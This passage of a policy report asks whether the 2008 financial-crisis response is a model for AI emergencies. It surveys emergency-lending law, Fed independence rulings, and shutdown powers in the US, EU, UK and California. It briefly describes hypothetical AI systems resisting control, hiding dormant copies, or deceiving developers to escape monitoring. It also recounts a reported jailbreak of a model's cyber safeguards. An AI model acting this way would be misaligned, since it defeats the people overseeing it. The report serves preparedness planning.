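His main model is the Stafford Act, the federal disaster relief law. Before declaring a "major disaster", the President must find that a natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane, earthquake or drought, has caused damage severe enough to warrant federal help. The Act also sets out the steps that follow, beginning with the appointment of a coordinating officer. He also cites the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under that law, the President may control the civilian distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce, critical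 and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

These laws are less exact than he suggests. Officials must judge whether damage is severe enough to "warrant" help, much as they must judge whether circumstances are "unusual and exigent". In the spring of 2020 President Trump declared COVID-19 a major disaster in all fifty states, although the Act's list of catastrophes does not mention disease. That was sensible, but it shows the weakness of lists. Officials facing a new kind of emergency must either stretch the list or do without the power. If Congress had listed financial triggers in 1991, it would surely have included a stock market crash but would hardly have thought of an insurer's collateral calls or a run on money market funds.

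Congress could reduce this problem by describing the harm, for example a sudden fall in lending across a whole market, instead of its cause. Menon does not work out a financial trigger of this kind. He also thinks Congress can hire its own experts to draft such laws, and cites the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in the 1970s. But Congress closed the office in 1995, so the example also shows how easily legislators can lose their expertise.

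The limits and use of Section 13(3) are already clearer to outsiders than they were in 2008, which Menon hardly acknowledges. The law still sets no factual trigger beyond "unusual and exigent circumstances", but Dodd-Frank restricted the tools, and the seven-day report to Congress is a large improvement on the Fed's three-year fight with Bloomberg over disclosure. In 2020 the Fed also published borrowers' names, loan amounts and terms every month for the programmes that used CARES Act money, and these disclosures did not start a run. However, most of those borrowers were not banks, and the 2023 programme did not publish its borrowers' names until after it had closed.

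If federal agencies hesitate, Menon hopes that states and private firms could step in, for instance with lending agreements between large companies. But the search for private money before AIG's rescue failed, which suggests that private firms could not be relied on.

### The Fed's independence in late 2026

Menon also argues against vague powers because experts may no longer be the people using them. A president who can dismiss an agency's leaders can influence how they use the discretion Congress has given them, and since 2025 the Supreme Court has greatly expanded the president's power to dismiss them.

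The Supreme Court gave the first clear sign in *Trump v. Wilcox*, in May 2025. President Trump had dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris from a board that hears federal employees' complaints, and lower courts had ordered the government to let them keep working. The Court suspended those orders while the cases continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it reasoned that both boards probably exercised considerable executive power, and that keeping a dismissed official in office harmed the government more than losing the job harmed the official. But it said the Fed was different, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

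In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided six to three on 29 June, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it protected the leaders of independent commissions from dismissal without cause. The majority argued that officials who exercise the President's power must answer to him so that he can answer to voters. It doubted that insulating them from the President leads to "a promised land of technocratic governance", and thought that they often become more dependent on Congress instead. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices warned that the ruling would let a president dismiss the heads of many other agencies without cause, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board.

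The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) the same day and exempted the Fed from this rule. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed, which she denies. The majority held that "cause" is a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. Before dismissing a governor, the President must give her at least some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. A court can also keep her in office while she fights her dismissal, a protection that Wilcox and Harris had sought and been denied.

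The exception is somewhat safer than the five-to-four vote suggests. Of the four dissenters, only Justice Thomas argued that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional. The other three mainly objected that the Court had decided too much too early, though Justice Barrett saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

The exception also has limits. In a footnote, the majority declined to say that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers that had little to do with monetary policy. Congress may therefore not be able to protect another kind of emergency regulator just by placing it inside the Fed. The Fed's lending in a panic seems secure, because the majority listed the lack of a lender of last resort among the causes of the nineteenth century's banking crises.

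The ruling does not guarantee that Cook will keep her job either, because the Court said Trump could try again to remove her. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) noted that presidents can still dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully. On 9 October 2026 Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). Its three members are his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other officials he chose.

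On 6 November both sides asked the judge to pause Cook's lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026). Ten days later her lawyer wrote that she would not attend the committee's hearing. He called the committee a façade for "a predetermined decision" to fire her, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that he left open the possibility that she would take part if the White House changed the committee's membership and gave her time to prepare. It gives the new hearing date as 14 December.

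A rescue like the one in March 2023 still needs the agreement of the FDIC board, the Fed Board and the Treasury Secretary. The President has always been able to dismiss the Treasury Secretary at will, and can now probably dismiss the FDIC's board members the same way. Only the Fed's governors are legally protected from dismissal if they refuse. The President can therefore stop an emergency lending programme through the Treasury Secretary, but still has to persuade the Fed to start one.

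## How closely would an AI emergency resemble the 2008 crisis?

The Fed can still lend in a panic, but a loan would not stop a runaway AI model. Writers who treat 2008 as a precedent for AI have more in mind than emergency lending. Some look at how governments acted during the crisis, and others at the rules that bank regulators adopted afterwards.

### What the comparison claims

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, make the fullest case in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They think binding international rules on AI are close to impossible for now, because the United States and China put national advantage first and private companies control the most advanced systems. They argue that a serious AI crisis could change this by making the consequences of inaction too great to ignore. To find out when a crisis leads to lasting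 cooperation, they interviewed experts and studied three earlier crises.

Their best example is 2008. The Chatham House paper credits the success of the response to four conditions:

1. Harm was symmetric. All the major economies suffered at once, so all had a reason to cooperate.
2. Central banks, finance ministries and international forums already existed.
3. The causes were clear, because officials understood how trouble spreads from one bank to another.
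4. A few bodies had enough authority to act without waiting for everyone whose consent they would normally need.

The second crisis was WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computer files and demanded payment to unlock them. In May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Private security firms and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the response through informal contacts, and Britain later reorganised its handling of cyber incidents. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that narrow technical crises suit fast action by experts. The experts did act quickly against WannaCry, but they were also lucky that a lone researcher could stop it by buying an internet address. Its makers had written it to shut down if it could reach that address. Some hospitals had switched off their own systems because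 central advice came too late.

The paper presents COVID-19 as a warning because the pandemic had the scale and urgency of the 2008 crisis, but the response lacked strong institutions and agreed facts. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not compel governments to act, and each responded in its own way. People argued about where the virus came from and whether to trust the scientists, and rich countries competed for vaccines.

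Wilkinson and colleagues say that the success of the 2008 response "remains disputed", that critics think it entrenched the power of technocrats, and that poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree on rules before a crisis.

They also judge success mainly by whether a crisis led to durable rules, such as the Basel III standards for bank capital, whereas a government facing a runaway model first needs to know whether officials can stop the harm. A response can do well on one test and badly on the other. The world contained WannaCry within days, for example, but the attack led to hardly any international rules.

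Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the reforms after 2008 rather than the rescues. Macro-prudential regulation deals with risks that build up across a whole industry, which a regulator can miss by checking one firm at a time. Under Basel III, banks with riskier assets need more capital, and the largest banks face stricter rules and must write plans for closing down safely, called "living wills". Mehta wants similar rules for the models that AI companies use internally, often before releasing them to the public.

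In place of a bank's risk-weighted assets, he would estimate how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

*compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of computing power, gives it an autonomy score of 0.8 and keeps it in a sealed test environment with a reach of 0.05. The model's score is 4. If the company then connects it to the company's main software systems and the model's reach rises to 0.5, the score rises to 40. The model is the same, but the company would now have to isolate it better, restrict its tools or pay for more outside audits.

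A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving less weight to hours from testers who depend on the company or have limited access. With Mehta's provisional weights, 500 hours by fully independent testers who can only send the model questions count as 100 hours. A third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

The scheme might reveal that several companies are taking the same risk at once, which no single company can see. But nobody has tested it, and companies would have an incentive to manipulate the scores, as banks did with their own estimates of risk. Mehta raises the objection that his measures could be "estimates layered on estimates" and give false assurance. His proposal is also mostly about prevention. Its closest equivalent to a rescue power is a set of plans for shutting down dangerous models, and Switzerland's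 experience with Credit Suisse shows that officials may not dare to use such a plan.

In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, the law professor Philipp Paech draws a lesson about emergency procedures by contrasting the chaotic handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, which relied on procedures prepared in advance. The piece summarises his OECD working paper, *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, which compares the 2008 crisis with the problems facing regulators of digital companies.

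The contrast is somewhat overstated, because the decisions to protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors and to create a new lending programme were both made on a single Sunday. The FDIC's quick sale of Washington Mutual in September 2008 is better evidence for Paech's point. Lehman went bankrupt that same month, and the same government did much better with Washington Mutual, where it had a practised procedure.

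### Did 2008 meet the four conditions?

Experts still disagree about what caused the crisis. *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (Lo, 2012) reviewed 21 books on it and found no single account that fitted them all. The official American inquiry had ten members, interviewed more than 700 witnesses and published three different conclusions. Lo also shows that popular explanations are less certain than they sound, including the belief that bank chiefs gambled because they were risking other people's money. One study of 95 banks found that chief executives held shares and options in their own banks worth more than eight times their annual pay. Other researchers replied that the heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman had already cashed out hundreds of millions of dollars.

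Officials did not need to settle these arguments to fight the panic. They recognised a run, and they knew from history that cash and guarantees can stop one. But they often could not tell, as in Ireland, whether a particular firm was short of cash or insolvent.

The 2008 crisis hurt some countries far more than others. One test for a systemic banking crisis in *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) is whether restructuring the banks costs the government more than 5% of a year's output. Ireland spent about 40%, while the $250 billion the US Treasury set aside to buy bank shares was less than 2% of American output. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within a week, but China's economy still grew by about 9% in 2009.

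Equal suffering therefore cannot explain why central banks cooperated. The Fed had dollars that foreign banks needed, and it had its own reason to supply them, since desperate foreign banks would have dumped American bonds. It also chose which central banks to supply. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because it shows that governments can cooperate without being equally hurt. But the largest swap lines went to close allies who already trusted one another.

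The condition about institutions fits best, at least for lending to banks. It fits AIG and Lehman less well, because no agency could wind them down. The G20 is also a doubtful example of a ready institution. Before the crisis it was a forum for finance ministers and central bankers, and its leaders first met in November 2008, after the main rescues.

Authority in 2008 was less concentrated than the paper suggests. Officials with the power to lend had the most freedom, and the Fed could lend after a single vote. But responsibility for money market funds was split among three bodies, and the House of Representatives voted down the $700 billion plan before passing it.

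The pandemic is another check on the explanation. In March 2020, the Fed reopened several of its 2008 programmes within days, while health authorities struggled. Both faced the same virus and the same political mistrust. Central banks were stronger institutions than health authorities, but they also had an easier job, because they were offering money to people who wanted it, while health officials had to persuade millions of people to stay at home.

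### Orders instead of loans

Most emergency tools used in 2008 gave firms something they needed. AIG's directors disliked the terms of its loan but accepted them within hours. An AI emergency would more often require officials to make a company stop doing something. If the evidence is unclear, the company may dispute it, especially if its competitors can stay open. Even if the company complied willingly, stopping would cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

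Money also worked in 2008 because a believable promise of it can end a run before anyone has to pay, as the Treasury's guarantee of money market funds did. A promise cannot stop software from deleting records or make a pathogen less dangerous. Mehta admits that AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. Governments would have no comparable backstop if his safeguards failed and a misaligned system spread.

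Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes what they might do instead. He separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI system works against attempts to control it. For accidents he proposes circuit-breakers, which cut a connection automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use the same idea when they halt trading after a sharp fall. Against a system that resists control, officials would take progressively stronger steps, from closer monitoring to cutting off networks and data centres. In the worst case they would shut down power supplies, although he warns that this could itself cause catastrophic harm.

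A bank run ends once creditors feel safe. Gruetzemacher argues that containing a hostile AI system would not be enough, because it might have left dormant copies on other machines, and that officials would have to remove the threat before restoring normal service. His plan is theoretical, and an automatic switch that trips by mistake could disconnect a hospital. Still, the powers that officials already had in 2008 to close a bank, halt trading or freeze assets are a better financial comparison for his plan than the AIG loan is.

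### Who would know what was happening?

In 2008 the Fed employed people who dealt with banks and bond markets every day. Governments have far less experience with frontier models. Chatham House notes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. The people who best understand a model usually work for the company that built it, so officials might have to ask that company whether its own product was dangerous.

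Officials had a similar problem with AIG, but they could at least compare the opinions of more than a dozen private firms and funds that examined its finances over one weekend as potential investors. Rival AI companies could also examine a suspect model, but its developer would be reluctant to show them its most valuable secrets. The rivals might also gain from a shutdown.

Financial trouble also shows up in public data. Regulators missed AIG's losses for months, but once a run began, anyone could watch interest rates rise and money leave the funds. Mehta points out that no market continuously prices the risk of an AI company's models. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no agreement on the best warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system, and no clear threshold for declaring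 an emergency. Detection depends mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently once people start using it. When anyone can download and alter a model, there may be no monitoring at all. According to The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI policy, the European Union, California and New York now require companies to report AI incidents, but those reports can help only if somebody has noticed the incident.

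Exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, suggest that finding the cause of an AI emergency could be the hardest part of responding to it. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) asked four groups to play the president's senior security advisers during a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water and power. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

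The players made incompatible plans depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war, including around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They found some steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they doubted that the government could shut down the right machines, or even knew where they all were.

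This was only an exercise, and RAND's staff wrote the scenario. By their count, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. The exercise still shows an important difference from 2008. The Fed could offer a bank the same loan whether the run had started with bad mortgages or a false rumour, and officials who misjudged a firm risked public money. The players risked a war with the wrong enemy if they misjudged the cause of the emergency.

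### Speed and second chances

Bank runs have become much faster since 2008. Customers took $16.7 billion out of Washington Mutual over ten days, according to OMFIF's *Silicon Valley Bank and the double-edged sword of digital efficiency* (2023). Silicon Valley Bank's customers took out $42 billion in one day, about 25 times Washington Mutual's daily rate. Laeven and Valencia put the $42 billion at nearly a quarter of the bank's deposits. AI could speed up runs further. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) built a mathematical model in which AI makes financial crises faster and more severe, partly because firms use the same data and react alike. They think the authorities will need their own AI systems to keep up.

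Officials in 2008 could also use weekends, when the American markets were closed, to arrange the sale of Bear Stearns and try to save Lehman. A runaway program would keep running through the weekend. If it could do serious harm within minutes, a committee could not approve the first response in time, so somebody would have to decide beforehand what a machine or a duty engineer may switch off. Not every AI emergency would be that fast. People can copy a leaked model within hours, but somebody who wants to make a pathogen with its help still needs materials, equipment and probably weeks of work.

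Officials could later correct some of the mistakes they made in 2008, such as the terms of AIG's loan, but not others, such as Ireland's bank guarantee. The damage to people who lost jobs and homes was harder to repair. But even a bad rescue usually left the government with something to recover or renegotiate.

With AI, the response may be easier to reverse than the harm. A company can switch a service back on after a false alarm, though patients may have died while a hospital's systems were down. But nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Gruetzemacher borrows a distinction from the 2026 International AI Safety Report between cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is impossible. Emergency powers are useful only in the first case, so he wants governments to put much of their effort into keeping control possible, for instance with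 physical power switches that software cannot override.

The greater speed of an AI emergency is a reason to act automatically and on weak evidence, but a mistaken shutdown could kill people. In 2008, lending too early was usually less harmful than lending too late. No similar rule holds for AI in general, because the safer choice depends on who relies on the system and whether the danger could spread until it could no longer be contained.

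### Would rival governments help?

The Fed's main partners in 2008 were friendly countries that also wanted a working banking system. Paech thinks digital regulation is harder because governments have no shared aim like financial stability and disagree about privacy, free expression and competition. That objection is stronger for everyday rules than for emergencies, because two governments that disagree about free expression can both want to stop an AI system from attacking hospitals.

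Military and commercial rivalry is a bigger obstacle. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the United States had no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry, and that China could not accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. An emergency might make each country more willing to help, but each would also worry about falling behind if it shut down its best systems. A central bank could lend dollars in 2008 without weakening its own country.

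China takes the risk seriously. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Officials in other countries could use this as a starting point for cooperation, but a domestic plan does not oblige China to share information with anyone.

### Where the precedent fits

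The table compares the 2008 panic with the three hypothetical emergencies from the start of the report. The AI entries are judgements about what would probably happen.

| Point | 2008 panic | Runaway model | Infrastructure attack | Leaked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main tool | Loans and guarantees that most firms wanted | Orders to shut down a service that customers rely on | Repairs and isolation, which the victims want; cash if payments stop | Removal of public copies; tighter control of laboratory materials |
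| Expertise and data | Good for banks, poor for AIG | Mostly with the developer | Spread among operators, security firms and cyber agencies | With the developer, outside testers and health specialists |
| Visibility | Runs visible, losses hidden | May look like ordinary faults at first | Damage obvious, attacker hidden | Leak obvious, dangerous users hidden |
| Speed | Days | Minutes to days | Minutes to days | Copies spread in hours; misuse takes longer |
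| Can the harm be undone? | Much of the money came back; many jobs did not | Partly, if backups exist and no copies survive | Mostly, unless people die during the failure | No |
| Help from rival states | Little needed | Needed if copies run abroad | Unlikely if a rival is the suspect | Needed from almost every country |

The precedent fits an infrastructure attack best, especially one on a payment network. The victims would welcome help, and banking and cyber security specialists already have some experience with such failures. If banks could not receive payments, the central bank could lend to them until engineers fixed the network, much as the Fed offered loans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A public guarantee might also stop frightened customers from starting a run. The precedent fits an attack on a power grid less well, because emergency loans and guarantees cannot restore electricity,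 and it gives no guidance on dealing with a hostile state that may be responsible.

For a runaway model, the closure of Washington Mutual is a better guide than the rescue of AIG. The FDIC took control of the failing bank and kept its customers served because it had legal power, trained staff and a buyer. An AI regulator would need the power to stop the model and a way to move hospitals and businesses to a substitute. Mehta's shutdown plans would encourage companies to prepare by testing whether their essential systems still work without the model. But the comparison covers only the copies the developer can reach, because a failed bank has nothing like copies running on rented servers in other countries.

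The 2008 response is least useful as a precedent for a leaked model. No firm would need rescuing, and an order to the developer would not affect copies that other people hold. Officials could ask websites to remove the files, warn suppliers of dangerous biological materials and prepare vaccines or treatments, but a malicious user would need only one copy to cause harm. The problem resembles an epidemic more than a bank run. The best chance to prevent harm is to protect the weights from theft, and that chance would have passed before an emergency committee met.

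## What could governments do in an AI emergency today?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department got a developer to switch off two of the world's most capable AI models within hours by sending it a letter under an export law. Officials had to improvise because Congress has given no agency a general power to stop a dangerous model. The European Commission has such a power on paper, but its procedures are slower. The British and Californian bodies that deal with frontier models can gather information but cannot order a shutdown.

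| Body | What it may order | How it learns of trouble | How fast it can act | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Export licences; its power over access to a hosted model is disputed | Tips, companies and its own testers | Hours | President; courts, in principle |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Nothing | Early access that companies grant voluntarily | Advice only | Commerce Secretary |
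| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing under the state's AI law | Compulsory reports from developers | Passes on information | Governor |
| European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Documents, its own tests and compulsory reports | Probably weeks | EU courts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Voluntary access and its own tests | Advice only | Ministers |
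| Federal Reserve | Nothing to AI developers; it can lend in a panic | Bank supervision and market data | Hours to days | Treasury Secretary, for emergency programmes |

### Two models disappear on a Friday evening

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had recently released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, were unusually good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic had given Fable 5 safeguards to stop customers from using it for cyberattacks. Another company, reportedly Anthropic investor Amazon, told officials that it had found a jailbreak, a method of getting around such safeguards.

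Accounts conflict about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Sacks also said the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

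The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, and made no exception for Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the danger. The government did not publish the letter, and the public could not read it until Bloomberg obtained a copy four days later.

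Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company, effective immediately, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of computer chips to China. It had never used one to cut off access to an AI model.

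The department relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation restricts exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order required a licence for every foreign national, including Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

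It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Someone in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

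The government's best reply is that access to a model is a little like handing over the technology if users can extract the model's abilities. A rival could do this through distillation, by asking the model an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet showing a foreigner that version does not count as an export under the rules.

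Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible, because some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled information. That would justify blocking those answers more easily than banning all foreign use. The reasoning resembles the Treasury's use of its dollar fund in 2008. Each step is arguable, but accepting the whole argument would let officials use export law to close almost any American online service with foreign customers.

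### Eighteen days without an explanation

On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

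Nobody outside the executive branch had to approve the order, and no court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it cancelled (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case once access returned. As with AIG, the emergency ended before a court settled what the law allowed. The 2018 Act also exempts decisions under it from most ordinary judicial review, so challengers mostly have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

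Many critics suspected that the export order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been fighting the company since February over limits on the military use of its models, and had labeled it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes another theory, that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company. None of this proves that officials acted in bad faith, but outsiders could not rule it out because officials published neither their evidence nor a standard that would apply to other companies.

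Others blamed a lack of preparation. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, said there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS. That is somewhat unfair, since Anthropic says the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. But officials learned of the jailbreak from a company, and they seem to have had no agreed way to judge how serious it was.

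The episode shows that an American official can stop a frontier model in an evening if one cooperative company runs it on its own servers. Selected users regained access two weeks later. Unlike the FDIC, which had arranged for Washington Mutual's customers to keep being served, Commerce made no such arrangement for Anthropic's customers, although they could still use the company's older models. The order also locked out some of the engineers who might have fixed the problem.

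### Voluntary promises in Washington

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports an access period of 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The order rules out compulsory licensing, and Just Security notes that it cites no statute that could support a licensing system.

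The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine new models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The center can advise the Commerce Secretary, but it cannot block a model or, unlike a bank examiner, demand access to what it examines.

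After what had happened to Anthropic, however, companies had reason to treat requests as orders. On 26 June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a general release about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

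Officials settled the framework with leading AI companies in early August and kept its details private. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. The Fed's section 13(3) was vague in 2008, but its text was public.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

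A White House task force, which adopted its charter in October, follows up on these promises. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies face no penalty for missing these deadlines. The auditors may well find problems early, but they report to the company's board, and the accord gives no official the power to act on what they find.

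### Emergency laws written for other emergencies

Several older statutes would give the President or a cabinet member wide powers in a disaster. Each fits part of an AI emergency.

| Law | What it allows | What triggers it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | Blocking transactions in which foreigners have an interest | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Exempts "informational materials"; fits a purely American accident badly |
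| Communications Act, 1934, section 706 | Closing or taking over wire communications | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Would cut off many innocent users |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Emergency orders to protect the power grid, for 15 days at a time | A written presidential finding of a grid emergency | Protects the grid; gives no general power over AI models |
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Directing scarce goods and services to national defence | A presidential finding of need | Designed to obtain supplies, not to stop a product |
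| Federal Information Security Modernization Act, 2014 | Ordering civilian federal agencies to repair or disconnect their systems | A serious threat to those systems | Does not bind private companies |

The government is best equipped for an attack on the power grid, because Congress foresaw that kind of emergency. For a runaway model, officials could probably combine several of these laws, but copies of the model would spread while government lawyers argued over legal definitions. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, so the government gave up that source of information.

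None of these laws helps much once a model's weights are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. Website owners and users might also challenge a removal order in court. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate such models.

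American states have emergency powers too. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) found that 35 state constitutions contain Cold War provisions for keeping government running after an attack. Legislatures have rarely used them, and courts have not said what events would trigger them.

### California collects reports

California went further than Congress in gathering information about AI safety incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

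Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. A developer would have to report a model that deceived it to escape monitoring, but only if this happened outside a test and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California might therefore have no right to a report in the leaked model case until somebody had been hurt, when it would be too late to contain the files.

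### Brussels can order a recall, London can ask

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

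This is much closer to a purpose-built emergency power than anything in American law, and the EU's Court of Justice can review how the Commission uses it. But it is a regulatory power designed for companies that cooperate. Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. A responsible developer would probably withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for that, but one that disputed the danger could keep selling the model while the case went on.

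Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. If a developer detected such a theft, European authorities would therefore learn of it sooner than Californian authorities.

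Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testing bodies in the world, and Anthropic consulted it before releasing Fable 5. It is part of a government department and has no statutory powers, so it cannot make a company hand over a model, report an accident or delay a release.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers a broad power to make emergency regulations when there is a threat of serious damage, for example to human life, communications or the supply of money, and existing laws would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. This power combines speed with a parliamentary vote better than the American statutes do, though no government has used it. Ministers would find it far easier to enforce the regulations against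 companies in Britain than to control servers in California.

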